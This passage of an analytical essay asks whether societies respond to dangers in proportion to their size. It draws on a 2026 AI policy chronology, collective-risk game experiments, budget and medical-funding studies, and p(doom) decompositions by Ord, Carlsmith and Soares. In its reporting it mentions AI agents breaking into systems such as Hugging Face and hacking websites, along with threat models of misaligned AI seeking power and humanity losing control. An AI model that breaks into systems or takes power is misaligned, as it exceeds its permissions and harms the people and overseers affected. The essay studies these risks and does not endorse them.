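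Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days from October 4 to report. Clayton told an interviewer that companies are responsible if their products hack a website. MeriTalk reports that the visa applications were among his reasons for considering mandatory incident reports. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, complained that the task force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

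The United States and China announced in September that they would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The channel does not limit either country's AI. Its closest precedent, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, made an accidental war less likely but did not reduce or cap weapons.

Binding rules came from elsewhere, and lawmakers had written most of them before the incidents. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, but the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. These laws mostly require companies to plan, test and report, and companies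 that comply may train any model they like. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### After the elections

Voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress in November. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Because the poll question combined AI with data centers, voters worried about extinction would have given the same answer as those worried about their electricity bills. The ballot measures suggest that many voters had local concerns in mind.

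In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. He asked Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next, and to let the government block training or release. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that on the same day Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

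Critics disagreed about whether this was too much or too little. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford to follow but small competitors can't. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical post by a software blogger at Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original training date, that the company decides for itself when the work is good enough, and that it kept releasing products on schedule. Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days before the essay. The blogger accepts that some delay happened, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

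In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that Amodei asked for far too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries probably have to agree on a slowdown. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes advanced AI can be safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says Amodei's underlying belief is that competent management and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz thinks this is largely true of today's systems but doubts that it will stay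 true.

The two sides therefore disagree more about how difficult safety is than about how important it is. If safety requires careful engineering, a few months of delay and good audits could make a real difference. But if it requires scientific advances that nobody has made, a six-week delay hardly matters, however much it costs the company.

Three serious bills were before Congress by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them.

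| Bill | Who would test models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary could block a release, and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |

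None of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, and it is the only one with support from both parties. Its emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Anthropic's draft bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress, would be much weaker. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under this draft the government could block a model only through a federal judge, and only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. AI companies have disclosed no incident that caused harm on that scale.

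AP found no consensus on which ideas could become law. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Did the incidents work as warning shots?

The Hugging Face break-in met most of the conditions for a warning shot. It was public, did limited harm, and involved the kind of failure that people worried about losing control of AI had already described. Governments and companies responded within months, but hardly any of their response was binding.

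| Response | Time after the break-in | Binding? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | One to three months | No | Over |
| AI companies endorse a slower pace | Two months | No | Repeated on November 30 |
| White House accord | 11 weeks | No | First deadline is December 31 |
| Super Intelligence Force | 12 weeks | No, it only advises | Report due around February 1 |
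| SAFE AI and MONITOR bills | Almost five months | If they pass | Not law |

This pace is not slow compared with the responses to earlier warning shots. The Montreal Protocol came two years after the first report of the Antarctic ozone hole, and the test ban came ten months after the Cuban crisis. In both cases, negotiations had started before the shock. The employees' request for tools to slow AI development suggests that similar groundwork for AI barely exists.

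Public opinion may have changed less than the headlines imply. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". But in a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72% already wanted to slow AI down. The polls asked different questions, so they don't show that concern fell, but they do show that most people were worried long before the break-ins by AI agents. The Pew Research Center, which asked the same question each time, found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, then stayed at about half through 2025. ChatGPT seems to have increased concern, but two more years of AI progress did not increase it further. The events of 2026 probably did more to make worried people give the subject greater weight than to make more people worried, as the exit poll suggests.

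In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how sudden disasters affect policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended more than a decade of deadlock in Congress, which passed a law on oil pollution in 1990. Nuclear accidents had less effect on Congress because supporters and opponents of nuclear power interpreted them in opposite ways. AI could follow either pattern. The companies, their employees and some members of both parties have drawn similar lessons from the events of 2026, but the president and his advisers see regulation as a threat to America's lead. This is close to Alice's prediction that a country would respond to a sign of danger by trying harder to build the technology first.

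Events unrelated to the danger also influenced Congress. AP reports that urgency increased in the first week of December because of hearings about Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and whether its products had reached China illegally. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties for tighter chip export limits as a result. Those limits might slow AI in China, but they were a response to a spying scandal and would have made as much sense if no AI system had ever misbehaved.

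### Adapting to AI

Societies can also reduce the harm from AI without slowing it down. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI capability once people have it. They compare it to adapting to climate change rather than cutting emissions. A society can avoid a harmful use of AI, defend itself when the use occurs, or remedy the damage afterward. For example, if criminals use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords, the company can keep staff contact details private, train staff to recognize such emails, and limit what a thief could do with anything stolen.

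Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will matter more as AI gets cheaper. Governments can watch a handful of developers, but not everyone who might eventually train a dangerous system. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

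In 2026 people adapted to the dangers of AI faster than they agreed on restraint. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. OpenAI reported it, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions. Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the organizations its agents had affected. After Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, cryptographers formed an emergency review group. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. The White House saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged organizations to upgrade at once.

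Incentives explain much of the difference. An organization that repairs its software keeps most of the benefit, as companies did before the year 2000, while a developer that holds back its best model loses money to rivals. Adaptation also gives people no reason to stop using AI, but it works best against harms people can survive and learn from. Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control among their examples, with defenses such as requiring a human to approve important decisions. After a complete and permanent loss of control, though, nobody would be able to apply a remedy.

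### Two readings of the record

On the hopeful reading, people are responding to evidence as it arrives. A research field of fewer than five people has grown to more than a thousand. Companies that ignored the 2023 request for a pause have since stopped some of their own training, and one has delayed its next model in the middle of a race. Hashim and colleagues observe that politicians who used to speak vaguely about doing something have written detailed bills. All this happened before AI had killed large numbers of people or cost anyone a billion dollars in a single incident. Schubert's sleepwalk bias would lead forecasters to miss this sort of change, since anyone extending the trend of 2025 would have predicted a continued retreat from regulation.

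The response looks worse when compared with the pace of the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that in about four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If some measure of capability doubled every six months, a law that took 18 months to come into force would apply to systems eight times as capable, by that measure, as those it was written for. Axios reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release.

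Making AI safe is also getting harder. Nat Purser, who works at an institute that wants mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Early safety research may make later work easier, as early effort did with CFCs, but each new generation of models also changes the problem.

Rohin Shah had hoped that institutions which took two months to react to COVID-19 would be fast enough for a danger that grew over years. Events since July 2026 partly support him. Companies and the White House reacted in two or three months, but only with voluntary measures. Binding federal rules are unlikely to take full effect before the middle of 2028, even if Congress passes the SAFE AI Act early in 2027. Whether that is soon enough depends on when AI systems can build their own successors without human help. Amodei thinks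 they cannot yet but may be able to soon.

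## What the cases share, and tests across many problems

People who argue about how well humanity handles danger keep returning to the same examples. Optimists mention the ozone layer and the year 2000 problem, while pessimists mention climate change and the first months of COVID-19. These famous cases are not a fair sample of the dangers people have faced, because they leave out important dangers that get less attention. Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated in 2022 that antibiotic-resistant bacteria had directly killed 1.27 million people in 2019, but the problem rarely comes up in these arguments.

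The choice of cases can distort the record. Suppose people handle 90 out of 100 dangers well, but writers discuss all ten failures and only five of the successes, because most successes are dull. A reader would see five successes in 15 cases and conclude that humanity usually fails. Writers who preferred inspiring stories could make a poor record look good in the same way.

Prevented disasters are also hard to recognize, as the dispute over the year 2000 computer repairs showed. People sometimes mistake a success for a false alarm, which makes humanity look worse than it is, and sometimes make the opposite mistake, which makes it look better.

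Extinction leaves nobody to record it, so every civilization that looks back on its history finds that it has survived, whether through care or luck. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this gap in the evidence the "anthropic shadow" in 2010, and researchers still disagree about how much to correct for it. Records of smaller disasters don't have this gap, so the mistakes of 2020 are easier to interpret than humanity's survival so far.

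Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by creating a small danger in a laboratory, or by studying many problems without choosing them for their fame.

### Groups that could lose their money

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues designed a game that many later experiments build on. They put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. The students knew this probability from the start.

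| Chance of losing everything | What a student could expect to keep if nobody paid | Average paid by a group | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €118 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €92 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €73 | 0 of 10 |

The students paid more when the danger was greater, which supports the weaker version of the proportional-response claim. But they paid only 1.6 times as much when the risk was nine times as high.

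The groups didn't behave like one rational agent either. A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20. A rational agent deciding for the whole group would therefore have paid the full €120 at a 90% risk, paid nothing at 10%, and been indifferent between the two at 50%. The groups facing a 10% risk wasted an average of €73 on a target they missed and had no good reason to reach. Half of the groups facing a 90% risk also missed the target, though most of those came close.

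*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) reports a longer version, run online with 286 people in Spain. Every day for 28 days, the researchers formed new groups of six and gave each person 100 points. A group had to contribute 300 points, an average of 50 from each member, to remove the danger. If it fell short, the risk that its members would lose their remaining points for the day was 90% during two of the weeks and 60% during the other two. Groups reached the target 75% of the time at the higher risk and 48% of the time at the lower one.

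Contributions differed much less than success rates. People gave an average of 52 points at a 90% risk and 48 at a 60% risk, so making the risk one and a half times as high raised contributions by only about 9%. That was enough for many groups to reach the target. When a problem has a threshold, a small change in effort can decide whether people succeed, and falling slightly short can waste everything they contributed.

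People's expectations of each other mattered more than the size of the risk. Participants told Szekely and colleagues they would give an average of 34 points if most of the group gave less than 50 and thought that was acceptable, and 52 points if most gave at least 50 and thought everyone should. Someone who fully understands a danger may therefore still do little about it if they expect others to do little.

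In June 2020, during the pandemic, Vriens, Szekely and colleagues repeated the experiment with 293 new people (*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, 2024). Groups again did better at a 90% risk than at 60%. They reached the target 63% of the time, compared with 62% in 2018, although the researchers had predicted that living through a real disaster would make people more cooperative.

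One of the earlier findings did not replicate. In the 2018 experiment, people who had first faced a 90% risk reduced their contributions only slowly after the risk fell to 60%. In the 2020 experiment, people in the same position cut their contributions at once, and their groups then reached the target only 31% of the time, even though a 60% chance of losing everything was still well worth preventing. Concern about SARS and nuclear war also faded while a large danger remained, but a game played for points is weak evidence about why that happened.

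### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The players in these experiments knew how much they needed to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. The players proposed a target and pledged contributions, neither of which was binding, and then bought chips. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group bought, but lost €15 if the group bought too few.

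When players knew that they needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups bought enough. In each of the two groups that failed, one person bought far fewer than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not make groups fail, as all ten that knew only that it would be between €10 and €20 succeeded.

When the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, all 20 groups failed. They promised slightly more than the groups with a known threshold but bought about half as many chips, an average of 77 to 80 instead of 151 to 156. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate negotiations, where governments agree on a goal, pledge less than it requires and may then do less than they pledged.

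The reason is that one more chip is worth less to its buyer than it costs. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to a buyer with €15 at stake, and the chip also returns €0.05, so the buyer pays €1 for a benefit of €0.20. The whole group gains ten times as much, or €2, so a planner would buy the chip.

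Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Hurlstone, White and Newell summarize the success rates in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. The middle column below follows from the payments in the game.

| Chips needed | Benefit to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
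|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it is the 150th | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups succeeded only where a chip was worth more than €1 to the person who bought it. The danger to each player was €15 in every row, so the size of the danger cannot explain the difference.

Later experiments mostly had similar results. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) found that every group that knew the threshold succeeded, and that uncertainty generally made groups do worse. Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning halfway through the game could help groups avoid the loss. They told 180 people in Australia that the threshold was between $0 and $240, and later gave some groups a narrower range.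 Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 had no effect. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 made people contribute more and avoid the loss more often, though not reliably.

A larger experiment shows that uncertainty about the threshold is not always so damaging. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell studied 150 groups of five, and each group could contribute up to 200 tokens. Uncertainty made no significant difference to total contributions when the average threshold was 100 tokens, but it lowered them when the average was 150. Groups that knew the threshold gave roughly what they needed in both cases. Their effort therefore rose with difficulty, as in the ten-state model when the states know the threshold and trust one another.

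Some groups in the same experiment learned halfway through that the average threshold had risen from 100 to 150 tokens. They then contributed much more, but the warning may have come too late for them to reach the higher target. A strong response to a late warning can therefore fail because people did too little earlier.

The stakes in all these games were small. Participants in the 2018 Spanish experiment earned an average of €20 for a month of daily decisions. Larger sums might not change behavior much. In 2008 Martin Kocher, Peter Martinsson and Martine Visser raised the stakes in a simpler cooperation game in South Africa and found no significant effect on cooperation. But no experimenter can test how people behave when they might lose their lives.

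Other differences matter at least as much. Players learned the exact odds from the experimenter and had no reason to doubt them. They all faced the same loss, and nobody made money from the danger. Governments must judge disputed evidence while industries that profit from the danger lobby them. But governments can also hire experts, negotiate for years and punish countries that break agreements, none of which these players could do. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how incentives change behavior than to how often humanity will succeed.

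### Public budgets and medical research

Government budgets provide evidence from thousands of real decisions. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), the political scientists Bryan Jones, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues examined yearly changes in spending on areas such as defense and education in the United States, Canada and several European countries.

Suppose a government adjusts each budget in proportion to the year's news about the problem that budget addresses. The news includes many items, such as new statistics, court rulings and scientific findings, some of which make the problem look worse and some better. When many independent influences add up and none dominates, their total approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, so yearly changes in spending should too. Most changes would be moderate. About one in 370 would be more than three standard deviations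 from the average, and fewer than one in a million would be more than five.

Jones and colleagues instead found the same pattern in every country. Most budgets hardly changed from year to year, moderate changes were too rare, and enormous changes were far too common. They think this happens because officials can attend to only a few problems at a time, and so ignore most signs of trouble until the pressure becomes too great, then make up for the delay all at once.

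For example, if the need for spending grows by 4% a year, a government that responds in proportion will raise its budget by 4% a year. A government that waits may do nothing for nine years and then raise its budget by 48% in the tenth. Both budgets reach the same level after ten years, so someone who checks only once a decade will see no difference. But the second government spends too little for nine years, which could be fatal if the danger arrives in the eighth.

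The news may not follow a bell curve, however. Wars and epidemics arrive suddenly, so a sudden jump in spending may be proportional to a sudden increase in danger. Bryan Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen partly answered this in 2003 by showing that American budgets changed in sharper jumps than election results or the subjects of congressional hearings. This suggests that the decision-making process adds to the delay. Some delay may also be sensible, because changing a program has its own costs. The budget studies are good evidence against smooth adjustment, but they don't show whether the most important problems get the most money over the long run.

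Research on medical spending comes closer to answering that. In 1999 Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe compared what the US National Institutes of Health spent on 29 diseases with the harm each disease caused. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. Funding had a correlation of 0.40 with deaths and 0.62 with years of healthy life lost to early death and disability. Funding had no significant relationship with how many people had the disease.

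A correlation of 0.62 means that disease burden accounts for about 38% of the differences in funding. AIDS and breast cancer received more than their burden predicted, and chronic lung disease received less. Leslie Gillum and colleagues found in 2011 that the match between funding and burden was modest and had not improved in a decade.

These results are fairly good evidence that effort rises with importance, but the conditions were favorable. One agency controlled the money, had statistics on the burden and employed expert advisers. Even a perfect planner would not match funding to burden exactly, because an extra dollar does more good where scientists have a promising idea. The study cannot separate that good reason for uneven funding from worse ones, such as effective lobbying.

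### Voters and treaties

Politicians who want to win the next election also have a reason to neglect disaster preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

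Voters may not have noticed the preparation, since governments spent much less on it and a strengthened building attracts less attention than a relief check. The result would then reflect ignorance more than indifference, but politicians would have the same incentive. The study also concerns floods and storms, which happen often enough for voters to learn from them. Voters have fewer chances to learn from pandemics, and they could not learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

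Dealing with most of the dangers that people compare to AI also requires countries to cooperate. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies of what treaties had achieved. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked as intended, while those on the environment, human rights, war and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the only feature within negotiators' control that seemed capable of making those treaties work better.

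This gives some context for the Montreal Protocol, which had trade sanctions and is better known than most environmental treaties because it succeeded. But governments negotiate treaties about hard problems, and researchers cannot observe what would have happened without them. A treaty may also influence countries that never join it, which would make members and nonmembers look alike. Hoffman and colleagues' findings are a reason to doubt that signing an agreement solves a problem, but they are weaker evidence that countries would have done just as well without one.

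### How people value large numbers

Governments might respond poorly to the size of a danger because individuals do. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of oil. They asked separate groups about 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this failure to value something more when there is more of it scope insensitivity.

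This experiment was flawed because the survey also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, so people who paid attention to the percentages had little reason to give different answers. In 1997 Richard Carson reviewed similar surveys and concluded that most found people willing to pay more for larger benefits. Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train replied in 2012 that an increase in what people will pay can be large enough to detect and still much too small to make sense. The claim that people are completely insensitive to scale has therefore held up less well than the finding that their valuations rise far more slowly than the numbers do.

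Studies of charity support the stronger finding. In 2023, Maximilian Maier, Stefan Schubert and colleagues reported four studies with about 2,000 participants in total. They did not find that people were willing to donate more to help larger groups, even when a series of questions drew attention to group size. A related, more famous claim that people give more to one identified victim than to a statistic failed to replicate in another 2023 study, by Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman.

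People usually respond more to size when they can compare several amounts side by side. A government can build such comparisons into its procedures. An agency that values each life it saves at $12 million will value a thousand lives a thousand times as much, however its staff feel about the number. President Reagan's economists used this sort of calculation to support controls on CFCs. But such calculations help only if somebody estimates the danger and officials act on the estimate.

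### The cases side by side

The table compares the historical cases on six features that could explain why some responses succeeded. "Consent" means the people or organizations that have to agree before the danger falls substantially.

| Case | Visible harm before the main response | Feedback on whether action works | Cost of restraint | Consent needed | Remedy | Time available | Adequate response? |
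|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Antarctic hole | Slow | Low | A few large producers and their governments at first | Substitutes, within a few years | Decades | Mostly |
| Climate change | Yes, and growing | Slow | High at first, now falling | Most large emitters | Partial | Decades | No, by the Paris goals |
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Rare, and often secret | High | Nine states | Partial | Minutes in a crisis | Unclear |
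| COVID-19 | Yes | Days to weeks | Very high | Nearly everyone, to contain it | None at first, vaccines within a year | Weeks | No, though vaccines saved many lives |
| Year 2000 problem | Only in tests and isolated faults | Immediate, in tests | Moderate | Each owner could act alone | Known | Years, with a fixed deadline | Yes, possibly excessive |
| Mirror bacteria | None | None | Low | A few laboratories, for now | Not building them | Probably a decade or more | So far |
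| AI | Break-ins, but no mass deaths | Quick for small failures, perhaps none after a loss of control | Very high | A few companies and governments, for now | Disputed | Unknown | Undecided |

Five of these cases have a fairly clear result, if mirror bacteria count as a success so far. In the three successes, restraint required at most moderate sacrifice, a remedy was available or expected soon, and action could begin without broad agreement. The two failures, climate change and COVID-19, had none of these advantages. Harm was visible in both failures but largely absent from two of the successes, so visible harm does not distinguish the two groups. Neither does the time available, because ozone depletion and climate change both allowed decades to respond.

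A danger's importance is an equally poor guide to how well people responded. They responded adequately both to mirror bacteria, which may be the gravest danger of the five, and to the year 2000 problem, which was probably the least grave.

Five cases can suggest an explanation but are too few to establish one. The three advantages tend to occur together, because a good remedy makes restraint less burdensome, which makes consent easier to obtain. If they count as one feature, the table contains about four separate features. A feature assigned to the five cases by coin toss would match all five results, in one direction or the other, one time in 16. With four features, the chance that at least one would match by luck is nearly one in four. Hindsight also affects the entries, because a remedy looks more available after someone has found it.

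The other evidence supports the pattern. Laboratory groups succeeded when an extra chip was worth more to the buyer than it cost, and states gain directly from the trade and finance treaties that tend to work. AI has one of the three advantages at present, because a few companies and governments could greatly reduce the danger. But restraint would be very expensive for them, and researchers disagree about the remedy. Nuclear weapons have a similar combination, and are the only older case in which nobody can say how much of the success was luck.

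## Whether high estimates of AI doom depend on the claim

Someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity may seem to be assuming that people will do little to prevent it. But a serious effort can fail if the problem is hard enough, and a weak one can succeed if it is easy. A short formula helps to separate these possibilities:

P = q(1 − rs)

P is a person's overall p(doom), q is the chance of doom if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, r is the chance that people make a full effort in time, and s is the chance that such an effort succeeds. An adequate response therefore has probability rs. In Schubert's terms, q is a warning and P is a prediction. The formula also separates whether people make a full effort (r) from whether that effort works (s), and s depends mainly on how difficult the problem is.

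Suppose q is 80%.

| Chance of a full and timely response (r) | Chance that it succeeds (s) | Overall chance of doom (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 30% |
| 70% | 30% | 63% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% |

Two people who both put r at 70% agree about how humanity will behave, but one's p(doom) can be twice the other's because they disagree about how hard the problem is. Two people with estimates of 63% and 73% can seem to agree, even though one expects people to try hard and fail and the other expects them to neglect a problem they could have solved.

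When q is 80%, P is above 50% if rs is below 37.5%. Someone who is certain of a full response still gets a P above 50% if they put s below 37.5%. Someone who thinks a full response has a 90% chance of working gets a P above 50% if they put r below about 42%. A high estimate therefore requires doubt that humanity will respond fully or doubt that a full response would work.

Low estimates can also rest on different assumptions. If q is 80%, P is 10% only if rs is 87.5%, so r and s must each be at least that high. That estimate depends heavily on people responding well. But if q is 5%, P cannot exceed 5% even if nobody does anything.

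The formula treats a response as either full or absent, though most responses fall somewhere between, and it leaves out timing. It also treats q, r and s as unrelated. But the proportional-response claim implies that r should rise with q, and a problem that is hard to solve may also be hard to notice. Finally, the formula assumes that a response never does harm and that publishing a forecast doesn't change what people do.

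### A 70% estimate and a 20 to 30% estimate

In an online discussion in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, put the chance of AI doom at 70% and called estimates below about 20% very unreasonable. Another participant replied that doom would be likely if people made only small efforts to avoid it. But he expected substantial efforts, so his estimate was 20% to 30%.

If both men put q at 80%, which is only a guess, the lower estimate requires rs to be between about 0.63 and 0.75, while Kokotajlo's requires 0.125. So the lower estimate does depend on expecting a good response.

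Part of the disagreement, however, was about how hard the problem is. The man with the lower estimate hoped that researchers would find a short description of something like kindness that they could aim an AI at, or that advanced minds would tend to converge on much of morality. He also hoped that AI would help people coordinate, perhaps after a damaging warning shot, and that they would use it to do alignment research on a huge scale. Kokotajlo gave the first hope about a 20% chance and thought things could still go wrong if it came true. Most of his own hope came from people agreeing not to build the dangerous kinds of AI for several years, which he also thought about 20% likely.

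In the bad future Kokotajlo thought most likely, the government regulates AI but gains little time, because companies weaken the rules or because fear of China prevents a slowdown when the time comes. Effort rises with the danger in that future, but not by enough. His estimate is therefore compatible with the weaker version of the proportional-response claim, but not with the belief that the response will be adequate.

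He had recently lowered his estimate from 85%, partly because leading scientists had voiced concern and the public had received warnings better than he expected. A third participant had become more pessimistic after the same events, which had ruled out some of the best responses as well as some of the worst. He had been counting on humanity handling AI especially well, with companies making serious efforts to avoid a race, and by 2023 that no longer looked possible.

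Someone in the thread also pointed out that 70% and 20% are closer than they look. Lowering an estimate of doom from 70% to 20% takes evidence that is about nine times as likely if humanity is safe as if it is doomed. That is slightly weaker evidence than it takes to go from 99% to 90%, where the ratio is 11.

### Estimates that already include a response

In his book on existential risk, Toby Ord gives a 1 in 10 chance that AI with the wrong goals causes an existential catastrophe within the next century. This estimate already allows for people responding as the danger grows. Ord wrote that his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed no change in concern and spending, but that those higher figures would have overstated the real danger. If the risk without a further response were 30%, for example, the response would have to prevent the catastrophe in two-thirds of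 the cases where it would otherwise happen to bring the risk down to 10%.

In 2025, MIRI wrote that its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near future. That estimate is conditional (q), while Ord's 10% is unconditional (P). MIRI's leaders and Ord probably disagree a great deal, but the gap between the two numbers exaggerates their disagreement.

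Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2024 that he personally thought the existential risk was above 50%, but he usually gives a lower figure because other people he respects think the risk is smaller. He has also said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years.

In a 2021 report, which he revised in 2022, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith built his estimate from six steps. The probability he gives each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the first five must happen by 2070.

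| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts with advanced skills, at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
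| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Most of the chance of a late recovery is in the fifth step, which gives people a 60% chance of regaining control after a disaster costing a trillion dollars. If they had no chance, the result would still be only 13%. Carlsmith's original estimate was low mostly because of other doubts, such as whether such AI would arrive by 2070 and whether alignment would be very hard. But some of the earlier steps also involve human choices, so humanity's response affects more than the fifth step.

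A known danger of splitting a question this way is that dividing any event into enough steps, with moderate doubt about each, produces a low probability.

In essays published in 2025, Carlsmith separated the technical difficulty of the problem from civilization's competence at dealing with it. He divided that competence into making AI safer, judging the risks accurately, and holding back when the risks are too high. He thinks people could use AI for much of this work, including alignment research and monitoring, which would raise both r and s. But he calls the present course extremely dangerous and sees no clear sign that governments will have the means or the will to stop AI development if safety efforts fail.

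### Hard problems and few tries

Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor as head of MIRI, wrote in 2022 that misaligned AI was more than 90% likely to ruin the world within our lifetimes. He listed many things that had to go right to avoid that outcome. The world had to leave some organization enough time to build safe AI and a workable plan for using it. Researchers had to see every lethal problem far enough ahead to solve it. And the organization had to tell real solutions from fake ones under enormous pressure.

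This looks like the multiplication problem in reverse, since a long list of requirements can make survival seem impossible. Soares answered that the requirements are correlated, because a civilization that can meet one can probably meet others. If three requirements each had a 40% chance and were independent, humanity would meet all three only 6.4% of the time. If the same competence decided all three, it would meet them all 40% of the time. He stayed pessimistic because he thought that competence was missing, citing the American response to COVID-19. He said the only thing that could defeat his whole argument was humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AI than it seemed to be about everything else.

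By his own account, Soares's estimate therefore depends on rejecting the claim that humanity responds to dangers in proportion to their size. But MIRI also wrote in 2025 that even a well-funded crash program would probably fail to identify safe solutions, because too few people could recognize them. MIRI wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence instead.

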